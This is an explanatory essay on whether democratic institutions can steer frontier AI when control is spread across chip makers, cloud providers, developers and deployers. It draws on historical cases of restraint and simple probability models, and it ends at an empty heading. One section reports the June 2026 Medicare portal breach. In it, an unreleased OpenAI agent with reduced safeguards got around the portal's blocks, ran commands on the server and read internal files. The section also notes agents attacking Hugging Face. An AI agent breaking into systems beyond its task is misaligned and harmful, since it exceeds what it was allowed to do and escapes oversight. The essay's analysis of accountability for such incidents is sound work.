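# Can democratic institutions steer frontier AI when control over it is spread among many actors?

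## Who decides how frontier AI is built and used

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the products that companies build on them. Such a model is a program with a very large number of numerical values, called parameters or weights. Its maker sets those values through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text, images and code and gradually adjust the values until the model's output is good enough. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need very large numbers of specialised chips, whose capacity the industry calls "compute".

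As of December 2026, the best models write and test software, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. As agents, they also carry out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports early signs that AI is speeding up AI development, and lists cyberattacks and biological misuse among the company's concerns.

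A frontier AI model passes through many firms before it reaches an office or a phone, and each firm makes decisions that the next one has to accept.

### Chips and data centres

Chip designers decide what the hardware can do and, when supply is short, which customers get it first. Epoch AI, a research group that studies how much AI hardware exists and who holds it, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. But Nvidia cannot easily turn away its largest customers, because four or five of them bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Governments also influence what chip designers make and sell. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD designed some chips around US export controls, and Chinese companies bought the vast majority of those chips, according to Epoch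 AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

Nvidia has its chips made by foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These figures cover chips for phones and televisions as well as AI. But TSMC's most advanced production lines were full that quarter, so it could decide which customers had to wait.

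AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that comes almost entirely from three firms. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of second-quarter revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Three months earlier, SK hynix had 58% and Samsung 21%, so suppliers' shares can change quickly even while the market stays concentrated.

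The finished chips go into data centres, whose owners decide where to build and how to divide the capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

Not all of this compute goes to frontier models. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. The other half is shared between its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and internal uses such as recommender systems, which pick the posts and advertisements people see. By outside estimates, Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommenders in mid-2025. Later that year Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, promised its new AI laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". A company can shift enormous resources towards frontier AI through an internal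 decision like this one.

### Developers

A developer is a company or other organization that trains a frontier model. It decides what to train, on what data and for what purposes, and how to divide its compute between research and serving customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used at the end of 2025. Each estimate is the number of H100s, widely used Nvidia AI chips, that would provide the same computing power.

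| Developer | Best-known model or product | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta AI | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

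These developers have the most hardware, but not necessarily the best models. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that all five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went partly to smaller developers, work in fields such as biology and robotics, and running open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its maker cannot withdraw it. Epoch AI judged the open-weight models from China's DeepSeek to be not far behind the leaders in quality.

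That balance may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic probably held between 15% and 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and both were adding to it faster than the industry as a whole. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would be using about 80% of it within five years. Epoch AI offers this only as a naive illustration, and it depends on investors continuing to fund hardware spending that is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

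The developer of a frontier model ordinarily decides whether to release it, to whom and on what terms. How much of that decision should pass to public bodies is disputed. OpenAI holds that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules for frontier AI, but its own proposal, in which it has an obvious interest, would leave the release decision with developers. The most capable models would have to be tested before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release, and if it didn't finish testing in the time allowed, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response to them, so the public would learn more about the model than it otherwise might.

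The developer also writes the terms of use, although a powerful customer may object to them. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company blocked the use of its models for surveillance and drones, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*.

### Cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, companies that supply computing power over the internet. A cloud provider decides which customers get capacity, at what price and for how long, and a developer without its own chips has to plan its training around those decisions.

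Amazon held 26% of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. The market was worth $168 billion that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. These shares cover all cloud computing. AI services make up about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and the companies' shares of AI services alone could be different.

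Cloud providers also operate between developers and their customers. The large ones all offer models made by other companies, including open-weight models, so they also decide which models a business can conveniently buy. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, OpenAI receives part of the revenue but has no operational control over the machines. Epoch AI estimates that counting this computing capacity as OpenAI's would raise the company's total by about a quarter.

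The stages overlap in other ways. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains models, and it rents compute to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre in Memphis, and part of another, from its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI), for up to $15 billion a year. Ramp Economics Lab now describes SpaceXAI as Anthropic's largest supplier of compute. Anthropic also appears in the Synergy figures as a cloud provider, with 2% of the market. The stages therefore represent different decisions more than separate companies, and rules for "cloud providers" and "developers" may both apply to the same firm.

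### Deployers and users

A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in a product, service or workplace. It chooses the model's task and how closely its staff must check the results. An insurer, for example, can have the same model draft letters or assess claims, with very different consequences for customers.

Many organisations deploy AI, though how many depends on what one counts. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The figure comes from Ramp, a financial platform that tracks payments by more than 85,000 American companies, and Ramp's customers are more comfortable with digital tools than the average firm. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, presents the Ramp figure alongside a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said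 their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. More than a third of those respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Neither source gives a share for the whole economy, but both suggest that a very large number of organisations make their own decisions about using AI.

Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that about 1% of the firms in Ramp's sample, some 850 companies, account for 80% of what the sample pays OpenAI and Anthropic. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported from the same data that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the median within the top 1% was about $10,200. Technology companies, financial firms and start-ups with venture capital make up much of this top group. A developer that wants to protect its revenue therefore has more reason to listen to these companies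 than to the other 84,000.

Even so, the uses of a model can change without any large actor planning it. In Ramp's data, customer support rose from 0.8% of AI spending in June 2026 to 13.3% in October. This happened because many companies separately decided to have chatbots answer their customers' questions, often using cheaper models.

The last group is users, who decide what to ask and whether to act on the answer. OpenAI's products and Google's Gemini app each have around one billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026). Some users can also choose between products, but employees generally use whatever their employer has bought, and people who apply for a loan or a benefit may never learn that a model was used in the decision.

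### Public institutions and the question

Elected bodies make none of the decisions described so far, but public institutions can influence all of them. Elected legislatures make laws. OpenAI cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state legislation on frontier AI. Regulators are agencies that apply such laws day to day, usually with powers to demand information and impose penalties. CAISI, as OpenAI envisions it, would not be a full regulator. Courts decide what the law requires in a particular dispute, and they can order a company or a government to stop what it is doing.

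The welfare state is less directly connected to the technology. Its public programmes, such as pensions, health care and unemployment pay, give people income and services whatever happens to their jobs. Workers can seek a say over AI in their own workplace through a union, which negotiates with employers on their behalf. A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, chosen by lot, to hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations, which the authorities may or may not have promised to follow.

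Whether any of these bodies controls frontier AI depends partly on how control is defined. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. By that standard, a government could have full control over which models its own offices use and almost none over what companies train next. A law also gives little control if it sets a goal nobody can achieve.

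Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that fewer and fewer actors may come to control AI's capabilities. They also warn that responsibility for the harm AI does to society may be spread over so many actors and systems that the usual ways of holding someone to account no longer work. Industry figures give some support to both worries. One company dominates the foundry market and five own most of the compute, yet many thousands of organisations choose which tasks to use AI for, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model.

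The frontier AI industry is concentrated in some respects and dispersed in others, so it is unclear which of its decisions voters can influence through democratic institutions.

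## What it means for a democracy to steer a technology

Steering a technology means deliberately changing what people build or deploy, through a body that citizens can replace or overrule. A parliament steers when it bans a product and the ban keeps it off the market. If the product disappears only because its manufacturer goes bankrupt, nobody has steered the technology.

An institution has to meet five conditions in order to steer:

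1. It learns what is happening in time to act.
2. It has the authority to decide.
3. It can enforce its decision, even against people who would rather ignore it.
4. It can revise the decision when circumstances or opinions change.
5. It answers to citizens, who can remove the people in charge or overturn what they decided.

The first four conditions resemble the general account of control that Chin and colleagues take from engineering and management theory. In that account, a controller repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, and it can also reset its goals. It also needs "requisite variety", which means enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. An agency with 20 inspectors and 2,000 sites to visit may have all the legal powers it needs and still lack this capacity. But a dictator could meet all of these requirements, so a definition of democratic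 steering also needs the fifth condition.

Institutions can meet each condition to varying degrees, but strength in one does not make up for complete failure in another. For example, a legislature with unlimited authority achieves little if it learns of a product two years after everyone has come to depend on it.

### Responses that fall short of steering

Governments often compensate people who lose from a new technology. A pension for typists made redundant by the word processor may be generous and fair, but it does not change the technology itself.

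Consultation lets people give their views but doesn't let them decide. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports the criticism that public engagement in science stays marginal because others make the key commitments elsewhere, often earlier. The same is true when an AI company invites comments on its rules but makes the final decision itself.

Courts repair past harm when they order a company to pay the people it has injured. A company that expects to pay again may design its next product differently, so liability law can also help steer a technology if the expected payments are large and likely enough.

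A ruler who answers to nobody may control a technology very effectively. The political scientist Allan Dafoe recounted in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who governed from the early 17th century, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make firearms until the skill was lost. The shoguns met the first four conditions but not the fifth. A president's order to an AI company counts as steering only so far as a legislature, a court or the voters can overrule it.

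Elected governments sometimes come close to the shoguns' method. France committed itself to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis without any public or parliamentary debate, according to *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by the research group AI Impacts. Voters could still replace the government, but only after it had committed.

American nuclear power raises a different problem, because construction of new reactors almost ceased and it is unclear whether anyone chose that result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeatedly tightened its safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts could not establish whether activists had planned this or whether the commission had little reason to care if anyone built reactors, in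 which case the United States largely stopped building them without deciding to.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The first condition is hard to combine with the third and fourth. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling).

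The ignorance and the later rigidity have a common cause. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, a technology's effects become evident only as companies deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to remove. A country that has built spread-out cities for the car, for example, can't easily go back to dense, walkable ones.

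Waiting for better evidence may not help if restraint prevents anyone from collecting it. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, is one such case. Opponents of experiments argue that nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but nobody has the evidence because opponents have stopped even small experiments, as Korzekwa (2023) points out in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

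To keep control possible, Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and keeping several options open so that society does not depend on one. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with these remedies.

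Frontier AI presents both sides of the dilemma at once. Regulators can study how people use today's models, but they know much less about the next ones. Developers may replace a model before the evidence about it is complete, while offices that reorganised their work around AI still depend on the technology. Collingridge's advice about small units is hard to apply in an industry where five companies own most of the computing capacity. Businesses that can switch between competing models keep some flexibility, but open-weight releases are harder to correct.

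### The argument that competition removes the choice

Even an institution that overcame Collingridge's dilemma might find that it had no real choice. Dafoe developed this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), a paper on the idea that technology follows its own course and societies must adapt. He restated it in the 80,000 Hours interview in 2025, by which time he was directing frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Technology only opens a door, he said, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". The argument has four premises:

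1. A technology gives its users an economic or military advantage.
2. At least one group adopts it.
3. The advantage allows adopters to take markets, resources or territory from groups that decline.
4. Groups under this pressure must adopt the technology too, or lose what they need to survive.

It follows that, in the long run, only adopters remain.

Dafoe's main example is again Japan. In 1853 Commodore Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He showed the Japanese what the ships' guns could do to the shore and told them he would return with more ships. Within about 15 years Japan had a new regime that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's leaders had been able to reject firearms for some 200 years, but only while stronger countries left them alone.

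The first premise is often doubtful when someone has to decide. A technology may also be useful to society without giving much advantage to the company or government that adopts it. Replacing coal with nuclear power, for example, prevents deaths from air pollution, but the power company doesn't get paid for that. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show strong resistance to temptation. In 2023 he expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. The number of businesses now paying for AI suggests he was right.

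Geoengineering is a counterexample to the second premise, at least so far. Korzekwa puts its possible benefits at $1–10 trillion a year and its cost at $1–10 billion, yet the countries with the most to gain have not pursued it. Climate scientists and activists held research back for years. But this restraint was fragile. After the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published an influential paper on the subject in 2006, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years. The second premise is already true of today's AI models, and it is an open question whether every developer could refrain from building a more dangerous successor.

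The third premise fits 19th-century Japan much better than modern Europe. Closing half of Germany's nuclear plants cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, according to research cited by AI Impacts. The corresponding benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was about $0.2 billion. Italy closed all its plants by 1990, after a referendum, and a later pro-nuclear government put the total cost at over €50 billion. Despite these losses, both countries are still rich and independent. Dafoe himself accepts that military competition has declined a great deal. AI may create more pressure than nuclear electricity did, because it has military uses and could improve productivity in many industries at once.

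The fourth premise leaves open when a country must adopt a technology and in what form. Two centuries of delay mattered to the people who lived through them. In another of Dafoe's examples, Britain kept local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until about the Second World War, when the extra cost became excessive. A country that has to use AI to keep up does not have to use it for deciding benefit claims or allow developers to publish every model's weights.

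The argument is therefore stronger over centuries than over the few years that an elected government has to plan for. It could be stronger for AI for two reasons. First, if AI gives its users a rapidly growing advantage, countries that choose not to use it may have much less time than Japan had. Second, people try to anticipate competition. Dafoe notes that fear of falling behind an adversary can be very motivating in domestic politics, so a government may give up a choice before competition forces it to.

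### The record of technological restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people should at least consider not building a dangerous machine. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned to challenge the common assumption that such restraint never works. Governments gave up radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and weather control in war, for example, and states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that they had started or considered. People probably underestimate how often restraint occurs because they rarely hear about weapons that nobody built.

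Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some look weak. For example, he attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the limits of batteries are at least as plausible an explanation.

Few of the cases in the essay are examples of democratic steering. A Soviet committee cancelled a national computer network, and rivalry between officials delayed India's nuclear weapons. In other cases, the people responsible thought the technology would not work or would cost too much. Only a few seem to reflect real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. These cases are good evidence that not every promising technology gets built, but much weaker evidence that voters can stop one.

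AI also lacks several features that made it easier to restrain other technologies. Maas explains in Verfassungsblog that some abandoned technologies needed many years of work with no profitable product along the way, and that a single institution sometimes ran the whole effort. AI has several developers, and they can sell each intermediate model. Korzekwa adds that a half-built nuclear plant is obvious, but a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine. The consequences of failure may also differ. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, whereas a single sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

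### Austria's referendum on Zwentendorf, 1978

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, as Hatz (2025) notes in a review of historical analogies in AI governance. Three democratic decisions about those technologies show how the five conditions apply.

Austria built its first nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna. Protests intensified from 1974, and in 1977 the opposition People's Party withdrew its support for the project. The governing Social Democrats continued to back it. Their youth organisation proposed a referendum, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. In June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky agreed to hold one, the plant was complete and had all its permits. According to *The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, the strongest argument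 for a Yes vote was the money already spent.

Voters had to decide on 5 November 1978 whether a law allowing the plant to start should take effect. There were 1,606,777 votes against and 1,576,709 in favour, as recorded in Surf Wiki's *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. The No side won 50.5% of the valid vote, a majority of 30,068. Some of those votes may have had little to do with reactors, because Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost. (He stayed, and won the next election.)

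In December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate electricity. Supporters tried several times to reopen the question, but in March 1985 the plant's shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. The project cost about €1 billion in today's currency, including maintenance and liquidation, and never produced any electricity.

Austria met all five conditions, although it barely met the first. The public decided very late, and Collingridge was right that this would be expensive. But nobody depended on Zwentendorf yet, so Austrians could reject it without giving up anything they already used. The plant was also a single building within Austria's borders. A frontier model may have millions of users before a parliament debates it, and a country that closes its own data centres can still receive AI services from abroad.

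### The end of American supersonic transport, 1971

In the 1960s the US government agreed to pay most of the cost of developing a supersonic airliner that Boeing would build. The government learned early that noise was an important drawback. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency had military jets fly faster than sound over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise. Environmental groups later campaigned against the aircraft, and many economists doubted that it would pay.

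President Nixon wanted to continue the project, but the House of Representatives voted against further funding by 215 to 204 on 18 March 1971, and the Senate did the same by 51 to 46 on 24 March. In May the House voted to revive the project, but the Senate refused.

This case meets the five conditions more clearly than Austria's does. Congress acted before the first prototype was finished, and it could enforce its decision by withholding funds. The decision also lasted despite foreign competition. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. Boeing prospered with slower planes. Dafoe's first premise did not hold here because the technology gave its adopters no commercial advantage.

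Congress has no comparable control over frontier AI, because private investors provide most of the money. It could stop federal agencies from buying a model, but developers could still sell to others. Congress would therefore have to regulate or prohibit the companies' work, which requires inspectors, penalties and probably years in court. AI also has far more commercial uses than a very fast airliner, so members of Congress would find it harder to conclude the country could do without it.

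### Sweden's referendum and its reversals, 1980–2023

Sweden voted on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Sweden had six reactors operating and six more finished or under construction. The ballot offered three options.

| Option | Proposal | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as electricity needs allow | 18.9% |
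| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Stop the expansion and close the six operating reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

The remaining 3.3% of ballots were blank. All three options ended in a phase-out, so anyone who wanted to keep nuclear power permanently had no option to vote for. The result was advisory, but parliament acted on it later that year by deciding that the last reactor should close by 2010.

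In 1997 parliament dropped the deadline, and by 2010 only the two reactors at Barsebäck had closed under the phase-out. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones at the same sites. Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because they were unprofitable. In 2023 parliament removed the limits on the number of reactors and on where companies could build them.

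Sweden's decision to drop the closing date for its reactors was both a failure of enforcement and a revision by elected bodies. A parliament that sets a deadline 30 years away leaves the difficult part to its successors, who may have other priorities. But citizens could vote out the parties that changed course, so they kept control of nuclear policy through parliament even though the 1980 referendum did not settle it. The limit of twelve reactors lasted much longer than the closing date, probably because respecting it did not require anyone to shut down a working plant.

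Sweden could change its nuclear policy slowly because a reactor runs for decades and its owner can switch it off at any time. AI developers replace their models within months, so a 2056 deadline for ending the use of a particular model would have no effect. A rule for AI would have to cover models not yet built, and parliament would need to review it far more often than Sweden reviewed its nuclear policy. Parliament could only partly reverse a permissive rule, because any weights that developers had published in the meantime would remain in circulation.

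## What diffuse control is and why no one may be answerable

Control over an outcome is diffuse when many actors each influence it and none can settle it alone. To settle an outcome, an actor must be able both to bring it about and to prevent it. Within the same industry, control can be diffuse over one outcome and concentrated over another. For example, OpenAI can settle by itself whether ChatGPT carries advertisements, but not whether chatbots in general do.

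### Suppliers, contributors and veto holders

People use the idea of diffuse control for three situations that work quite differently.

Some outcomes need only one willing supplier. If eight companies sell much the same model, no single company can keep it off the market, because customers will go to the other seven.

Other outcomes add up from many small contributions, like the recent shift to chatbots in customer support. A single contributor can neither bring about the overall result nor prevent it. The parts may also interact in ways that nobody planned. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its components, and they add that components which each behave well can still produce a bad result together. One of their scenarios is an electricity market in which AI trading agents behave like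 a herd and make prices volatile. (They constructed the scenario and did not observe it.)

Finally, some outcomes need everyone's consent. A bill in the US Congress must pass both the House and the Senate, so each chamber has a veto.

A government that wants to stop something therefore has to know how control over it is spread. If the suppliers are interchangeable, it must reach all of them. If several actors each hold a veto, it needs to persuade only one. If many actors each contribute a little, it usually has to change a general rule or a price.

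### Bans and seizures of power

Suppose a government bans a dangerous AI service that eight interchangeable suppliers could offer. Each supplier independently obeys with probability 0.9. The ban holds only if all eight obey, which has a probability of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. The ban is therefore more likely to fail than to hold, even though each supplier is fairly law-abiding. For the ban to hold nine times out of ten, each supplier would have to obey with probability of about 0.987.

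Now suppose a president plans to seize power illegally and needs all eight companies to cooperate, perhaps because each runs a different system that the army or the civil service depends on. If each company has a 50% chance of cooperating, the plan has about a 0.4% chance of succeeding.

Diffusion in these examples weakens bans and protects against seizures of power. But the companies in the first example are interchangeable, while those in the second each hold a veto. The results reverse if the companies swap roles:

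| | One willing company is enough | All eight companies are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the ban holds, if each obeys with probability 0.9 | 0.43 | almost 1 |
| Chance that the seizure succeeds, if each cooperates with probability 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

If eight companies have capable models and a president plotting against democracy needs only one, the president has eight chances to find a willing supplier. Having many AI companies therefore protects a democracy only if the plotters need every one of them.

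The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. AI companies rent hardware from each other, share investors and answer to the same governments. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that, with probability *c*, some common influence makes all eight companies choose alike, and that otherwise they decide independently:

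- The ban holds with probability 0.9*c* + 0.43(1 − *c*).
- The seizure succeeds with probability 0.5*c* + 0.004(1 − *c*).

If *c* is only 0.1, the probability that the ban holds rises slightly, to 0.48, while the probability that the seizure succeeds rises almost 14-fold, to about 0.05. If *c* is 1, the eight companies behave as one, and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5. A president who can threaten every company at once, or a data centre they all rely on, could therefore remove most of the protection their number seemed to give.

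Companies also react to each other. Once seven have obeyed a ban, the eighth could have the whole market to itself. If this temptation lowers its probability of obeying to 0.5, the chance that the ban holds falls from 0.43 to 0.24. In a seizure of power, the first companies to cooperate may convince the rest that resistance is hopeless. If two cooperate with probability 0.5 each and the other six then follow with probability 0.9 each, the seizure succeeds with probability 0.13. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that companies' reactions to each other can matter as much as their number.

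### Many hands and accountability sinks

When something goes wrong, citizens need to know who should answer for it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

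Thompson was dissatisfied with two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish a minister who knew nothing and could have done nothing. Blaming everyone equally makes no distinction between the person who designed a bad policy and the person who typed it up. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person's action or failure to act helped cause the outcome and, if so, whether that person had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

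Thompson did not accept that officials escape responsibility just because someone else would have done the same thing in their place. Each of the eight interchangeable companies in the example could truthfully make a similar excuse, that its customers would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

Dan Davies, a former Bank of England economist, describes a related problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), which he calls an accountability sink. This is an arrangement that leaves nobody to answer for a decision, usually because a rule or procedure has replaced a person's judgement. For example, an airline gate employee tells passengers that company policy doesn't allow a refund. The employee cannot change the policy, and the passengers cannot reach anyone who can. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

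The problem of many hands arises when too many people take part in a decision for any one of them to be answerable, whereas in an accountability sink nobody seems to have made the decision. A sink also prevents an organisation from learning, because complaints go no further than staff who can do nothing about them.

### The Medicare portal breach, June 2026

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, had a website that gave researchers access to aggregate statistics. An OpenAI agent broke into this website early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show what happened next. The dates up to 19 September are from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on those documents. The last date is from Coker's *OpenAI Agent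 Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
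| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials find out | 92 |
| 24 September | News of the breach becomes public | 97 |

OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it went to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal's blocks were clearly telling the agent "no" and that the agent found a way around them.

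The agent made the server run instructions it sent through the public reporting page, without using an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Nobody told the agent to break in, and a parliament cannot hold a program to account, so Thompson's first question applies to the people around it. OpenAI's staff contributed by giving internet access to a model with reduced safeguards. They may have had some excuse in June if they did not expect the model to attack a website. Services Australia contributed by keeping a vulnerable old system online, though it did not know about the flaw.

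The delay is much easier to judge. OpenAI discovered the breach during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August at the latest, yet it waited another 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia. The company said it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If Altman already knew of the breach, he could have told Marles then.

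OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 in the morning to a mailbox for cyber security tips from the public. Staff checked the mailbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. It took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. The Home Affairs minister, Tony Burke, later said that AI had cut the time between discovering a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. At that speed, a criminal who had found the same flaw would have had time to exploit it before anyone opened the email.

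The government could do little about the breach before OpenAI reported it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered it otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). No law required the company to report it. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that Australia's National AI Plan had relied on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws, and that the country's new AI Safety Institute could advise but had no legal powers. The national crisis management framework had no category that clearly fitted an AI incident, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*.

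Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, even though the prime minister had already described the breach at a press conference in New York. This comes close to an accountability sink, an arrangement in which no one can be held responsible.

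Parliament could at least demand an explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised, after Altman had declined to appear. By the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It promised to notify affected organisations immediately in future and to review its agents' tests back to November 2025.

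In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions their users did not intend. A new regulator will be able to test models and impose significant penalties. Ministers will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such harm. But the government does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the June breach.

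This case is only partly an example of many hands. Several people and organisations contributed to the break-in, but a single company ran the agent, stored the records and decided when to tell Australia. The missing element was a legal duty to report. Such a duty is harder to write when more organisations are involved. In other incidents, OpenAI reported that its models had reached the public internet during third-party evaluations because a testing environment was misconfigured. A law would have to specify whether the developer, the outside tester or both must report such incidents.

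### Open-weight models

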